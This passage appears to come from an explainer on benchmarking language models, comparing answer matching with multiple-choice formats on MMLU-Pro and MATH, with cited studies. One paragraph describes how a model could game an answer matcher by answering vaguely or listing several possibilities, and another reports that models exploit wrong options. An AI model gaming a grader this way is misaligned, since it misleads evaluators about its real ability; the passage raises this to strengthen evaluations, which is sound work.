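Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without a list, and other questions need the options to show how detailed the answer should be. To select suitable MMLU-Pro questions, Chandak and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3 rate them, which left 5,500 of 12,000. Human graders then accepted 493 of the 800 they sampled from these. These results suggest that roughly 28% of the test's questions can be used without options, though the strict rating probably excluded some suitable ones. The selection also favours science and mathematics and removes many questions in law, psychology and history.

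A question with several right answers needs a reference for each of them. Asking where Einstein worked, for example, would require a full list of his employers, or a date in the question. Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks such as translation, summarisation, proofs and programming, where good answers can differ too much to resemble a reference. For programs, running the code is a better test.

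The reference has to be as detailed as the question requires, because the matcher is instructed to accept an answer only if it contains everything in the reference. An answer may be more specific than the reference, so the answer "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. If the reference for Becquerel's birthplace is "Paris", the answer "France" should fail, so the question has to ask for the city here too.

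The instructions allow numerical answers an error of up to 1%, which is sensible for a physical quantity but not for a year. Taken literally, they would accept 1911 as a match for 1903, since the two differ by only 0.4%. Software that generates questions from records can identify which answers are years or identifiers and require an exact match for those. For names, it can often compare the answer with the recorded alternative names and use a language model only when none matches.

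A model could also try to get credit from the matcher by answering vaguely or listing several possibilities. The instructions make this easier because they permit additional correct answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well matchers resist such attempts. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores and treating a model that does well only with matching as suspect. Asking for one short final answer would prevent the most obvious form of this.

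Answer matching appeals to evaluators who generate questions mainly because it needs no distractors. Chandak and colleagues argue that writing specific questions may be easier and more useful than improving wrong options. Balepur and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that traces the history of multiple choice, disagree that the format must be abandoned and recommend refining it with methods from educational testing. The choice between matching and multiple choice depends partly on the source material. A table of birthplaces supplies short, unique answers that suit matching. A question about why a machine overheats may have several good answers, and options would make clear which one the evaluator means.

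### Judging options separately or showing them late

Some formats keep the options but limit how a model can use them. In one, the model sees the question with a single option at a time and says whether that option is correct. It gets credit only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. The model therefore can't compare the options, for example to pick the odd one out, and random guessing gets a four-option item right only one time in 16.

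On MATH, this method estimated that the model could solve about 50% of the problems, close to the 52% found by answer matching, but only because errors in both directions nearly cancelled out. Its π of 0.43 means that it agreed with the ground truth on only about 72% of individual questions. Bad distractors also distort the results, because a model that correctly accepts a second true option fails the whole item.

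Another format hides the options until the model has finished reasoning, and the same model then picks the option that fits its answer. A program can score the chosen letter, so this format doesn't need a second model. Raman and colleagues used it to measure the benefit of seeing the options early. They conclude that multiple-choice scores remain a good guide to how models perform without options, as long as the models reason only before they see the options. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that making the wrong options harder does not reliably stop models from exploiting them.

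This format also needs questions that make sense without the options. The researchers used a text search to remove stems that mention the options, such as those containing "which of the following", and stems that end in the middle of a sentence. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. An evaluator who generates stems can avoid the problem by requiring complete questions.

The main difficulty is that many reasoning models always reason before they answer. When such a model sees the options in the second step, it can start again and test each one. Raman and colleagues could not turn off reasoning in some models, so they also tried adding "none of the above" to the options. One of the original options was then no longer guaranteed to be right. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points for most models, which suggests that they had relied partly on the list. Some of the drop may instead reflect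 a bias against choosing "none of the above".
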